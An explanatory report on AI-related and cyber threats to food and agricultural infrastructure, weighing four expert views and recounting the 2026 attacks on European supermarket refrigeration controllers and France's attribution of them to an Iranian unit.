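# AI-enabled threats to food systems and agricultural infrastructure

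## What the food system runs on and three routes of attack

The food system is everything that brings food to people: seed, fertiliser, farms, processing, storage, transport and shops. Attackers may want a ransom, publicity for a cause, or an advantage in a war, and people attacked food supplies for such reasons long before computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because it may help attackers, and because farms and food companies are coming to rely on it. Specialists disagree about how much either matters.

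In the United States, official concern about attacks on food first focused on biological threats. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which requires firms that make, process, pack or hold food to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Penn State Extension's *Registration of Food Facilities* (2023). In 2004 President George W. Bush told federal agencies to defend farming against disease, pests and poisons, including any that terrorists might spread. Much of the concern was about deliberate disease, the intentional spread of a plant or animal disease to harm farming, which many writers call agroterrorism.

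In 2022 President Joe Biden replaced the Bush order with one that also covered cyber threats, alongside chemical, biological and nuclear ones. By November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had published a report on the subject. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) concluded that the spread of technology in food and farming had made the sector more vulnerable to cyberattacks such as ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment.

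### From the feed trough to the shop shelf

Milk is a useful product to follow because it spoils quickly and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has surveyed dairy farm equipment in unusual detail.

It starts with the crops that cows eat. A farmer growing maize for feed may plant it with a tractor that steers by satellite, then use soil sensors and aerial images to decide how much water and fertiliser each patch of the field should get. Farming guided by satellite positioning, sensors and software is called precision agriculture. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, brought together companies, research institutes and government agencies to review where the food system uses AI. For this early stage, CSIS's *AI and Global Food Security* lists tools that speed up crop breeding, turn satellite and sensor data into advice on irrigation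 and pests, and forecast prices to help farmers choose what to plant and when to sell.

On dairy farms, computers feed and milk the cows and keep their records. *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026) estimates how common each technology is from USDA surveys, the latest of which covered 828 farms in 2021.

| Technology, 2021 | Share of US dairy farms using it | Share of US milk from those farms |
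|---|---|---|
| Production records for each cow | 63% | 90% |
| Milking units that detach automatically | 46% | 83% |
| Computerised feeding | 10% | 52% |
| Computerised milking | 13% | 45% |
| Milking robots | 3% | 6% |

Large dairies bought most of this machinery, so the one farm in ten that had computerised feeding produced over half the country's milk. In this survey, computerised milking means a computer monitors each cow's milking and collects data on the cow, while people still do part of the work.

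Milking robots automate more of the process. When a cow walks up to the stall, the system identifies her by her electronic collar and opens the gate if she is due for milking. The robot then cleans her teats, locates them with lasers or ultrasound, attaches four cups in turn, and measures the milk's yield and quality during milking. The first of these robots appeared in the Netherlands in 1992. By 2017 there were more than 35,000 on farms worldwide, the vast majority in Europe, so milk production depends on them more there than in the United States.

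*Securing Texas Dairies* (Neupane, Ceja and colleagues, 2026), a guide for milk producers from the Texas A&M University System, describes manual milking in a barn designed for robots as practically impossible and warns that cows suffer acute physical stress if ransomware disables the machines. For dairies with little automation, it warns of simpler risks, such as fraudulent emails and personal phones on the same network as farm equipment.

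Software used alongside the milking equipment tracks what each cow eats and how she moves and chews the cud. *Safeguarding digital livestock farming* (Neethirajan, 2025) describes AI models that use these records to predict illness or the best time to breed, and online dashboards that let vets and nutritionists monitor the herd remotely. Many barns also have automated fans, sprinklers, heating and lighting.

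A tanker takes the milk from a chilled tank to a processing plant, which heats it to kill bacteria, cools it and fills the cartons. Industrial controllers run the pumps, valves and heaters. These controllers are operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as refrigeration, irrigation or processing lines. The plant's office computers, which handle orders and invoices, are separate from these controllers, but a company that cannot see its orders may have to stop production even when every pump still works. AI is used mostly for inspection at this stage. CSIS mentions cameras paired with machine learning that sort and grade produce and detect contamination, as well as software that tunes processing lines. Two executives at NSF, which certifies food plants, told the trade magazine Dairy Foods that ransomware is the biggest threat to dairy processors' operations,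 and that they see attackers increasingly targeting temperature control and inventory systems.

Many supermarket chains now use AI demand forecasts to help decide how much milk to order, according to CSIS, and some use AI to mark down cartons that are close to their date. The refrigeration that keeps the milk cold also has networked controllers. GAO's *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern* describes how hackers recently used such controllers to warm fridges and freezers at hundreds of European supermarkets.

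Very little of this chain needs AI to run. AI gives advice, makes forecasts and spots defects, while ordinary controllers do the heating, chilling and pumping. A dairy company that lost its demand forecasts for a week would order badly, but if it lost its refrigeration it would have to pour milk away. The chain also depends on sectors outside the food business. *Food and Agriculture Sector*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists water, transport, energy and chemicals as critical dependencies.

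### How many farms and plants, and how digital

The United States had 1,865,000 farms in 2025, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026). Nearly half had sales of less than $10,000 that year. About 185,000 farms (9.9%) had sales of $500,000 or more, and they worked half of all farmland.

Only 22% of US farms used precision agriculture in 2025, down from 27% in 2023, according to USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025). The survey question was broad and included satellite guidance, drones, electronic animal tags, precision feeding and robotic milking. It is unlikely that almost one in five of the farms using such equipment gave it up within two years, so some of the fall probably comes from differences in who answered and how they read the question. State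 figures ranged from 4% in West Virginia to 50% in North Dakota, with Iowa and Illinois at 42%. If other crops and livestock resemble milk, farms with this equipment produce well over 22% of American food.

Simpler kinds of dependence are much more common. The same survey found that 85% of farms had internet access and half bought seed, feed, parts or other supplies online, up from 32% two years earlier.

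Counts of food plants vary with what they include. USDA Economic Research Service's *Food and Beverage Manufacturing* gives 42,708 establishments that turned raw commodities into food or drink in 2022, with meat the largest group by sales and dairy the second. FDA (2026) lists 74,900 domestic human-food facilities registered in January 2026, including places that only pack or store food. CISA's overview of the sector gives more than 220,000 registered facilities, but this almost certainly includes foreign ones and so overstates how many American sites an attacker could affect. The FDA's *Food Facility Registration Statistics* (2021) shows 220,586 registrations in December 2021, of which only 93,284 were in the United States.

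The world has about 570 million farms. *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), estimates that 85% of them are smaller than two hectares and that these smallholdings occupy 9% of the world's agricultural land. CSIS's roundtable paper *AI & Global Food Security* notes that such farms often don't use precision agriculture. Farms larger than 1,000 hectares make up 0.1% of the total but work half the land. Large farms also produce a disproportionate share of food, though output is less concentrated than land. FAO estimates that farms larger than 50 hectares supply about 60% of the world's food energy, while smallholders grow nearly 60% of the food in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

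This pattern affects which threats farms face. Most of the world's farms have little internet-connected machinery for an intruder to tamper with, but crop disease and jumps in grain prices can still harm farms without computers. Smallholders typically buy more food than they sell, so a price rise that benefits a large exporter can leave them hungry.

### Machinery, disease and markets

Public discussion of attacks on food covers three routes. The first is through machinery, meaning the computers on farms and in plants, warehouses and shops. The most common form is ransomware, which may never reach a pump or a fridge. The other form is direct interference with operational technology, and discussions of it regularly raise two weaknesses. One is exposed controllers, devices that run physical equipment and can be reached by anyone on the open internet. The other is unsupported equipment, which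 is still in use although its maker no longer issues security updates. This is common in the food industry, where a cold store or a milking parlour can outlast its software by many years. Whether an intrusion hurts one business or hundreds depends largely on which products and services the businesses share. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when many sites fail together because they rely on the same product or service. Neethirajan warns of something close to this, writing that a breach at one cloud provider could spread across many connected farms.

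Disease is the older worry. The attacker infects crops or livestock, and much of the loss may come afterwards, when authorities destroy herds or crops to stop the spread and importing countries close their markets. Because these diseases also occur naturally, investigators must first establish that there was an attack at all, which makes attribution, the work of finding out who was behind it, harder than usual. The main protection is biosurveillance, which is routine testing and reporting meant to find disease early. The main concern about AI is that a model might explain to an untrained person what once took years of study. How far this applies to farm diseases is disputed. AI also helps defenders by detecting sick animals early, whether the infection was natural or deliberate.

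The third route is through markets. Food prices depend on expectations about harvests, stocks and trade, so a false belief that spreads widely enough can shift them for a while even if no crops are lost. AI makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce. It also shapes expectations directly, because traders, food companies and governments have begun to use AI forecasts of commodity prices and shortages. Real shocks provide material for rumours. CSIS reports that world food prices reached a three-and-a-half-year high in July 2026, which it attributes to the Iran war, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and fighting around the Black Sea. The routes can also overlap. Neethirajan argues that an interruption to milk or poultry supplies could cause panic among shoppers and distort prices.

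### AI as the attacker's tool and AI as the target

The phrase "AI threat" covers two different things, which causes much of the confusion in this subject. In the first, the attacker uses AI. The attacker might ask a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, or might use an AI agent, which is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. The agent could send the email, read the reply and decide what to do next.

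The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the other means available. Suppose a criminal gang using ordinary tools would break into one in ten of the food companies it targets, and two in ten using an AI model. The uplift is the one additional company in ten, and blaming AI for both break-ins would overstate its effect. Uplift can also mean faster or cheaper attacks, or letting someone attempt what only experts could do before. It varies by route of attack, and a model that helps greatly with software may be of little use with a plant disease.

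In the second meaning, the victim depends on AI. Someone could feed a forecasting model false data or tamper with the model itself, and CSIS lists manipulation by bad actors among the risks of AI in precision agriculture. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, already uses an AI tool called SCOUT in its African operations to help decide when to buy food and where to store it, and CSIS estimates that it saved about $6.2 million over 18 months. If the tool failed, an agency that had given up its older way of making those decisions would be worse off than one that had never had the tool.

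The two kinds of threat can occur separately. Someone can corrupt a forecasting model's data without using AI, and an intruder using an advanced AI agent may find no AI on a farm's network, only an old pump controller. Dependence on AI can also cause harm without an attacker. CSIS lists inaccuracy and bias among the risks of AI on farms, and asks who should be responsible for the damage when a farmer acts on bad advice.

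## Four views of how serious the threat is

Some people who write about AI and attacks on food worry most about attackers' new tools, some about old equipment that nobody maintains, and some about the food system's growing reliance on the same few automated systems. A fourth group accepts much of this but doubts that it would leave many people short of food. Several of these writers were reacting to the attacks on European supermarket fridges in October and November 2026.

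### AI makes a poorly defended target easier to hit

Small farms used to have some protection because they were not worth a skilled intruder's time. In *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Carleton University in Canada, Daigle and Odd argue that AI is removing that protection, a change they call a watershed. They write that farms have connected their equipment faster than they have learned to secure it, and that AI now makes break-ins quicker and cheaper, so even small, scattered farms have become worthwhile targets.

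The argument is that cheaper attacks matter most for victims that criminals used to ignore. Suppose one attempt in fifty on a small farm ends with a $10,000 ransom, so each attempt earns $200 on average. A criminal who must spend a day on every attempt would do better to attack a large meat company. If software can make the attempt for $20, the criminal can profitably try every farm in the county. Few of these previously ignored victims employ anyone to look after computer security.

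Norton and Sachs (2026) make a broader case in *Malevolent, Misaligned, and Misused*, an article in Food Safety Magazine, a trade publication. They point out that people with modest technical skills can now approximate in hours analysis that once took teams of experts months. Food companies have meanwhile put AI into inspection, cold storage, delivery planning and product recalls, each of which gives attackers something new to corrupt. AI has also made evidence easier to fake. A fabricated whistleblower video or a flood of invented complaints could damage a brand or push a company into an unnecessary recall.

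Norton and Sachs want companies to keep using AI, but with a person approving any AI decision to release a batch or start a recall. They also want companies to hire people to try to fool these systems before a criminal does. They say that hardly anyone understands food microbiology, computer security and AI safety together, and that universities are not training such people. Their article is weaker on what has already happened. It asserts that hostile groups increasingly use AI for campaigns against meat and against food companies, but it names no case, and most of the threats it describes are things attackers could do.

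The other half of the argument is that food is a soft target. Sikorsky and Cicarelli (2026), in *Risks to NATO Food Security in the Age of Hybrid Threats*, supply much of the support for this. Both work with the Center for Climate and Security, a research institute in Washington, and their subject is "hybrid" hostility, which mixes cyberattacks, economic pressure, disinformation and sabotage while stopping short of open war. They give three main reasons for concern:

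- Much of the food sector runs on ageing infrastructure that its builders never designed to withstand modern cyberattacks.
- Food passes through chokepoints such as processing plants, cold stores and distributors, so an attack on one large distributor could stop deliveries to hospitals, schools or a whole region.
- Defence ministries think about biological threats to their troops and agriculture ministries think about agroterrorism, but the two rarely work from a shared picture of the threat.

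Sikorsky and Cicarelli add that companies and agencies reported 40 cyber incidents in American food and farming in the first quarter of 2024, compared with single digits a decade earlier, though some of the rise may come from better reporting. They mention AI only as something farms are adopting and do not claim that it helps attackers, so a reader who thinks AI is irrelevant to the threat could agree with nearly all of their article.

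The most direct claim about AI by an American official concerns disease. Ashley Grant, the senior biodefence adviser in the Department of Homeland Security's health office, testified to a House subcommittee on 11 February 2026 that advances in biotechnology and AI have made it easier for governments and others to develop and use biological agents that could devastate crops and livestock (Grant 2026, *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism*). She recommended better biosurveillance, stricter precautions against infection and faster response.

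Grant's statement matters because her office leads the department's risk assessments for food and farming. But her written testimony mentions AI in only one sentence, without an example, and does not separate its effect from that of cheaper and better biotechnology. Jeff Cooper of the department's science directorate, who testified with her, said that critical data are limited or incomplete for many agricultural diseases. Grant may still be right that AI increases the threat, but if the department's scientists lack basic data on the diseases, it is hard to see how anyone could measure precisely how much AI adds.

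### The weakness is neglected equipment, with or without AI

The fridge attacks are the best example supporting the second view. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that the French supermarkets had been running old refrigeration technology that no longer received updates, was connected directly to the internet and was protected only by default passwords. He said it was not an AI attack, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). The same day, Liz Lloyd, the UK's cyber minister, also blamed poor habits such as weak passwords.

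Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, which sells cybersecurity software, put the point more sharply. She said nobody had needed a "zero-day", a flaw that the product's makers do not yet know about. In ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), she described the attacks as "technical debt coming due". Technical debt is the cost that builds up when an organisation keeps postponing maintenance. She complained that organisations are spending heavily on AI while the systems that keep food cold often run on hardware that has had no funding since it was installed.

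AI's uplift to these attacks looks close to zero, because the attackers could have succeeded without it. NCSC officials were a little more careful, saying that advanced AI probably would not have been needed, according to The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026). Outsiders could not rule out that the attackers used AI to save time, since nobody had publicly identified them by early November.

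This view is attractive because it gives shopkeepers practical steps to take. The NCSC recommends keeping devices up to date, limiting who has administrator access and backing up important data, all of which helps whether the intruder is a teenager, a spy or an AI agent. But Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, pointed out that supermarkets connect their fridges to get warnings before food spoils, cut their energy bills and let technicians fix faults remotely. A chain that disconnected them all would waste more food in an ordinary year.

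People who quote Horne for the second view sometimes leave out that he expects AI to make attacks more common. He called the fridge attacks "just the foothills" and expects a huge rise in the number of incidents, because he thinks AI will make it easier to find old weaknesses and exploit them at scale. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) likewise warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left organisations exposed to AI. The agency's annual report rates it highly likely that criminals will carry out a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

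The same report predicts that attackers will use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to discover new flaws. This prediction may become outdated sooner than the rest of the forecast. The week before the report appeared, governments and companies were rushing out fixes for two critical flaws, discovered with the help of AI, in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. If AI regularly finds new flaws in well-maintained products, replacing old equipment will still help, but it will no longer remove most of the risk.

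The second view also has nothing to say about disease. A farmer can't update a wheat field.

### Disruption is likely and shortage is not

People who hold the third view mostly accept that attacks will happen and will cost money, but they doubt that a brief disruption at a company would leave people without food.

Specialists who spoke to the trade publication AgNavigator after the fridge attacks broadly held that a single incident is unlikely to cause system-wide food shortages, although an attack at a critical time of year, or on technology that many businesses share, could seriously disrupt supply (Morrison, 2026, *After the freezer hacks*).

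The reasoning depends on having many suppliers that can replace one another. If one dairy closes for a fortnight, others can process some of its milk while shoppers buy a different brand. In a simplified example, a region has ten equal dairies, each running at 85% of capacity. If one shuts, the other nine can make up the loss with a little capacity to spare. If two shut, the remaining eight can supply only 94% of the usual amount at full capacity, and if three shut, only 82%. In general, the region copes if it loses a smaller share of its capacity than normally stands idle, which here is 15%.

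Real food supply adjusts less easily than in the example. Milk spoils, tankers have to reach the other plants, and a yoghurt plant can't start making infant formula overnight. Some areas can also run short while national supply looks fine. But the example shows why a single attack, even a bad one, usually harms one company without causing a wider shortage.

Despite its title, *Cyberattacks Put Our Food Supply at Risk* (Charlebois, 2026) belongs with this view. It describes the harm in Canada as discarded stock, missed deliveries, emergency repairs and lost sales. A grocer may have to throw food away even after the fridges are running again, because nobody can establish how warm it got or for how long. Repeated attacks and higher security spending could raise prices over time, though competition or a weak bargaining position may force some companies to absorb the cost. The burden falls hardest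 on people who already struggle to pay for food, but it is much less severe than a food shortage.

*Digital food chain*, an article for the Institute of Food Technologists, a professional society, makes an older version of the argument. It distinguishes high-effort from low-effort attacks and concludes that low-effort attacks are unlikely to cause major losses to major companies. That distinction was sensible when effort was a good guide to damage, but it becomes less useful if AI lets someone mount a once high-effort attack with little effort, as Daigle and Odd, and Norton and Sachs, expect.

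### Dependence on shared automation is the larger exposure

The fourth view is that the risk starts with farms' own choices. As farms hand decisions about water, fertiliser and pests to the same software, a single fault could affect many of them at once. An attacker could cause that fault, but so could a bad update or a badly calibrated sensor.

Asaf Tzachor of Cambridge University and four colleagues gave an early statement of this view in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in February 2022. They expected commercial farmers to come to rely on a few machine-learning platforms. Deliberate attacks on those platforms could then do disproportionate harm, because each would influence large areas of cropland. They gave as much attention to accidents. If the same algorithms water, fertilise and inspect huge fields of one genetically uniform crop, one error in the model could lead to over-fertilised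 soil and large-scale crop failure. They also raised the possibility of something like the "flash crashes" of financial markets, where automated systems react to each other faster than people can step in.

One of their details looks weak now. The platforms they named, TensorFlow and PyTorch, are toolkits for building models. Two farm companies can use the same toolkit to train different models on different data, so a mistake in one company's fertiliser advice would not automatically appear in the other's. A security flaw in the toolkit could affect both, but that is a narrower worry.

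Later writers have shifted their concern to more plausible risks. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, quotes the 2022 paper's warning about cascading accidents and cyberattacks, and adds that whole sectors increasingly depend on a few dominant foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their own products. Two advice services that run on the same foundation model may well share its errors and outages. The study also describes how separate AI systems might interact to cause failures that none would cause alone.

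In *Identifying systemic risks and mitigation strategies of artificial intelligence in agriculture*, Yuan and Sun (2026) reviewed 125 papers selected from nearly 17,000. They list cyberattack as one of four technical risks, alongside equipment that wears out or misreads in mud and heat, models that give poor advice outside the region where they were trained, and decisions that nobody can trace. As an example of the last, they describe an AI irrigation system that suddenly overwatered a crop and rotted its roots. The farmers could not tell whether a sensor or the algorithm had failed, so they had nobody to hold responsible. Yuan and Sun also warn that AI may give similar farmers in a region the same planting advice, leaving them all growing the same thing and adding a biological dependence to the digital one.

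*AI through the looking glass* reports on workshops in which participants discussed AI in the agri-food industry. They assumed that farms using AI would outcompete the rest, and some feared that farmers who later could not maintain their systems would be unable to return to farming without them. Participants thought that widespread failure of these systems, whether caused by hacking or a power cut, could endanger the whole food system. Workshops like these are poor evidence of how likely the feared outcomes are.

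Matt Allen, who directs the US Department of Agriculture's homeland security office, has made a related argument without mentioning AI. Speaking at the same hearing as Grant, he asked Congress not to concentrate too heavily on biological threats. He said farming also depends on seed stock, satellite positioning, labour, cold storage, transport, ports and timely market information, and that losing any of these could lead to cascading disaster. His testimony also tempers the fourth view, since most of these dependencies are older than farm AI and would remain if farmers stopped using it.

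### Which views can be true together

The first two views are easy to combine. Neglected equipment provides the openings, and AI makes them easier to find and use, so each problem makes the other worse. Horne believes both. His side and the first side disagree about emphasis, and therefore about spending. Carignan complains that AI is drawing attention and budget away from dull maintenance. They would disagree about the facts only if AI turned out to be good at breaking into well-maintained equipment.

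The first view is also compatible with the third. AI could double the number of attacks on food companies, and shoppers might still notice only slightly higher prices if the attacks came at different times and hit different suppliers. If Daigle and Odd are right about small farms, spreading production across many of them no longer protects each farm from attack. It can still protect the public from shortages, unless one attacker can hit many of those farms at once.

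The four views' remedies are harder to reconcile than their diagnoses. People who hold the second view want supermarkets to replace discontinued controllers with modern ones that the makers update automatically. People who hold the fourth view would point out that this may make even more shops dependent on a few suppliers, each remotely connected to every shop it supplies. The new controllers would probably be much safer on most days, but a bad update could be worse than anything the old ones allowed. Norton and Sachs acknowledge the same tension when they call centralised data a double-edged sword.

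The third and fourth views conflict more directly, although less than it first appears. Dairies can cover for one another only if they do not all fail together, and AgNavigator's specialists made an exception for shared technologies, the fourth view's main concern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper mostly about much larger disasters, distinguishes common-mode failure from propagation, which people often confuse in this debate. In a common-mode failure, many systems fail for the same reason, as when hundreds of shops lose their fridges because they use the same type of controller. In propagation, one service fails and brings down another that depends on it, as would happen if the spoiled food left warehouses full and farms unable to deliver. The paper notes that simultaneous failures do not prove that one caused another, and that the consequences depend on which functions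 fail, for how long, and what alternatives exist.

So supporters of the fourth view have to show that the software is shared, that the failure would outlast stocks, and that people could not simply do the job by hand.

### The questions on which they part

The NCSC expects AI to help intruders carry out more attacks of familiar kinds. Daigle and Odd expect criminals to also use it against a different set of victims. A rise in attacks on small farms would support their view, as would cases in which intruders used AI to break into up-to-date equipment.

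Grant says AI has already made deliberate disease attacks easier. Allen did not dispute that, but he wanted Congress to spread its attention more widely. How much AI adds to the threat depends largely on whether would-be attackers have been held back by a lack of knowledge or by a lack of something a chatbot can't supply.

The idea that a false story could move food prices is the least developed of the five. Norton and Sachs write about damage to brands, and a scare about one brand mostly sends shoppers to another. Charlebois writes about costs that build up slowly. Neither source shows that a false story could move the price of wheat, which is set by professional traders who watch harvests, stocks and shipping.

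The third and fourth views differ on how far a failure would spread. Supporters of the third count the suppliers who could step in, while supporters of the fourth count how many of those suppliers use the same product. Both numbers matter, but few public sources report how many suppliers share a product. Daigle and Odd want Canada's government to map these shared digital dependencies and rehearse how food would keep moving when digital systems fail.

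Grant's hopes rest partly on biosurveillance catching attacks in time, but Norton and Sachs expect attackers to feed false data to the warning systems. Some attacks are obvious. According to ABC News, a butcher in Athens told Greek television that his staff discovered the tampering when they started work at 4 a.m., and a technician had the fridge back under control two hours later. But an infected herd may look healthy for days, and a slightly wrong forecasting model may look fine for a whole season.

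## What attackers have done so far

### France, October 2026

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, intruders took remote control of refrigeration systems in hundreds of French shops and made them heat the food. This lasted about six hours, according to ABC News' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026), and shops threw away fresh and frozen stock. Antony Bohne, who runs an Intermarché supermarket in Paris, saved most of his fruit and vegetables because one of his suppliers got an alert at 4 a.m., but it was too late to save his frozen food.

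Early counts of the French supermarkets hit by a cyberattack that disrupted refrigeration were too low. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026), a report for the cybersecurity news site The Record, cited a French broadcaster's figures of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. The Paris prosecutor's office later counted around 700 victims, or roughly 7% of France's approximately 10,000 supermarkets.

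The French government published its own account on 9 November, written by the Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre, which joins the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, with military and intelligence services. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) counts about 700 affected retail sites, along with several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some cooperative food factories. At least 15 sites had fires, so the attackers put buildings at risk as well as stock.

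On the same night, the attackers interfered with equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects, and the Centre regards this as part of the same attack. The attackers may therefore have gone after whatever poorly protected industrial equipment they could reach, and done the most damage where that equipment was keeping food cold.

Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of about ten. The broadcaster BFMTV put the losses at several million euros, while Intermarché alone reported losing tens of millions in a single day. *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*, published on the French government's information site Vie publique, gives several tens of millions of euros in lost food. The higher figure looks more plausible. Spread over 700 sites, €5 million would be about €7,000 each, which seems low for a supermarket that has to empty most of its fridges and freezers. A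 total of €30 million would be about €43,000 each. But Intermarché's reported loss would account for most or all of the national total, so either the chain's figure includes lost sales or the national figure is too low.

Finance Minister Roland Lescure said the attack posed no risk to France's food supplies, and by Wednesday shops were restocking. In the same week Ahold Delhaize, the parent of a large Dutch supermarket chain, shut down some systems as a precaution, which stopped home deliveries and disrupted supplies to its shops. ABC News later said the first round of fridge attacks affected France, Belgium and the Netherlands. But the Dutch national cyber agency had said in October that it saw no reason to think the incidents in Europe's food sector were linked, so it is safer not to include the Dutch stoppage in the French total.

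### Eleven countries, November 2026

Three weeks later, in the early hours of Monday 2 November, suspected cyberattacks hit supermarket freezers again across much of Europe. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reported more than 50 affected shops in Belgium and over a dozen more in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Swedish retailers said a limited number of smaller stores were affected. A supermarket manager in southern Sweden told the broadcaster TV4 that staff could not turn the temperature back down and that everything was ruined.

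The list of countries grew over the following days. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (DomainTools Investigations, 2026), an overview by a security company's research team, adds Portugal, Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania, as well as attempted attacks on British meat plants. *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) puts the total at more than 100 establishments, including cold stores at three sites of France's national blood service, where staff had to move some blood to other units.

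The second wave therefore reached many more countries but far fewer sites, about half of them in Belgium. The published evidence doesn't show why fewer sites were hit. Shops may have disconnected their equipment after the French attack, the November attackers may have been less capable or less well prepared, or other countries may have had fewer fridges open to attack.

Repairs could be slow even where the damage was limited. Sabcobel, a Belgian installation company, sent out technicians from 1 a.m. and found about 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages. Its chief executive said these needed physical modifications as well as new software, so technicians had to visit each affected shop rather than fix all the units with a remote update.

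### Old equipment, open to the internet

ANSSI said the French attack targeted remote controllers from several brands. Press reports named two manufacturers, Danfoss of Denmark and Copeland of the United States, which said the affected devices were mainly discontinued products that no longer received security updates. This fits Richard Horne's account of exposed controllers with default passwords.

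This explanation is well supported for October and less so for November. Horne was describing the French shops, and on 3 November British officials said little about the previous day's attack. But an Estonian contractor said the intruders in Estonia had reached an older Danfoss system, and the Dutch broadcaster NOS reported that Copeland equipment was among the targets in Belgium. Retailers' accounts of what happened to their freezers in November also closely match those from France, so the same weakness probably explains both waves.

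Early warnings had included a security company's count of more than 2,700 Danfoss refrigeration controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Attackers had also already sabotaged supermarket fridges. In an October 2025 newsletter, Danfoss described a campaign against Russian supermarkets at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and another in which hackers got into 40 stores in Israel. It said all the Israeli stores had lacked an adequate firewall or a secure private connection.

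In the Russian case, attackers targeted supermarket refrigeration before the public had any chatbot that could have helped them. The invasion began in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared. In 2026, attackers hit more shops, and these were in countries that were not at war with their neighbours.

### Who was responsible

Nobody publicly claimed the French attack for the first three weeks. François Deruty, a former operations director at ANSSI who now works for the security company Sekoia, said in mid-October that the culprit could be anyone from a sophisticated state-backed group to a disgruntled French student. A student was a serious possibility at the time because high school pupils had been protesting since September about understaffed and run-down schools.

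On the day of the second wave, Katrien Eggers of the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium said that nobody knew who was behind it and that "it may never be possible to identify them". She was talking about the November attack, a week before France named anyone for the October one, but people have since quoted her as doubting the whole affair.

Two pro-Russian hacker groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, then claimed in a video that they had carried out the attacks that affected Sweden and other countries (Sweden Herald, *Pro-Russian hacker groups claim responsibility for attacks on refrigeration systems across Europe*, 2026). Denmark's civil protection agency said it was too early to tell whether either group was involved (B.T., *Pro-russiske hackere tager skylden for cyberangreb mod kølesystemer*, 2026). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the allegations against Russia ridiculous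 (Kitson, *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*, 2026).

A claim like this is weak evidence. Groups that want attention get it whether or not their claim is true, and these two made theirs after the damage was in the news. A convincing claim would have included something only the intruders could have known. Peskov's denial is no stronger, since a government would deny the attacks even if it were responsible.

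On 9 November France accused Iran of the attack. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, was responsible, and he summoned the Iranian ambassador. In its statement, the Coordination Centre said a cyber unit called Shahid Kaveh carried out the attack. The Centre says the unit runs large campaigns against industrial equipment, mostly in Israel and the United States, and hides behind online personas that pose as independent activists. American agencies had already linked the unit to attacks on US water utilities, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026).

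Iran had a motive, having been at war since February 2026. Hackers had already hit other countries' public services during the conflict. Shahid Kaveh had also claimed a sabotage campaign in March and April that included Israeli refrigeration equipment, so in October it would have been repeating something it said it had done before.

The Centre gives four pieces of evidence, which deserve different amounts of weight:

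- The attackers used the same computer infrastructure to scout other French industrial equipment in the same period, in a way that investigators already associated with the unit. This is the strongest evidence, because sharing a rival's infrastructure is harder than copying its methods. It still depends on investigators having identified the earlier scouting correctly.
- They used a search tool that the unit habitually uses. Other hackers can use it too, so this adds little by itself.
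- A propaganda outlet tied to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October. By then the attack was in newspapers across Europe, and any anti-French outlet might have done the same.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi, Iran's main language, in the attackers' infrastructure. An impostor could have planted these.

The Paris prosecutor's office added that internet addresses in the case led to devices in Iran, according to Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026). The office opened a judicial investigation into the unit's head and two deputies and, as Martin reported, asked for international arrest warrants. Naming individuals would be risky for a government that was guessing, since they could later appear in court or produce evidence that clears them.

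Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation "baseless and malicious" and said France wanted to distract attention from its own policies, according to Xinhua's *Iran rejects France's accusation of involvement in cyberattack* (2026). Iran routinely denies such operations, so its denial is weak evidence against the accusation. France's intelligence services probably also have unpublished evidence that could support their case, but outsiders can't check it. The French attribution for October is probably correct.

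The two accounts conflict less if they refer to different waves of attacks. The French statement covers only 11 and 12 October. The Russian groups claimed the attacks in several countries including Sweden, where shops reported trouble only in November. Both accounts could be true if an Iranian unit carried out the first wave and Russian sympathisers imitated it three weeks later. The same Iranian unit could also have carried out both waves, with the Russian groups taking credit for its work.

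Press coverage has tended to merge the two waves. The Irish Times' headline *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026), for example, covers the whole continent, which goes further than the French statement. As of 9 November, France was the first government to accuse anyone, and its accusation did not extend to the second wave, about which Eggers' doubt still stood.

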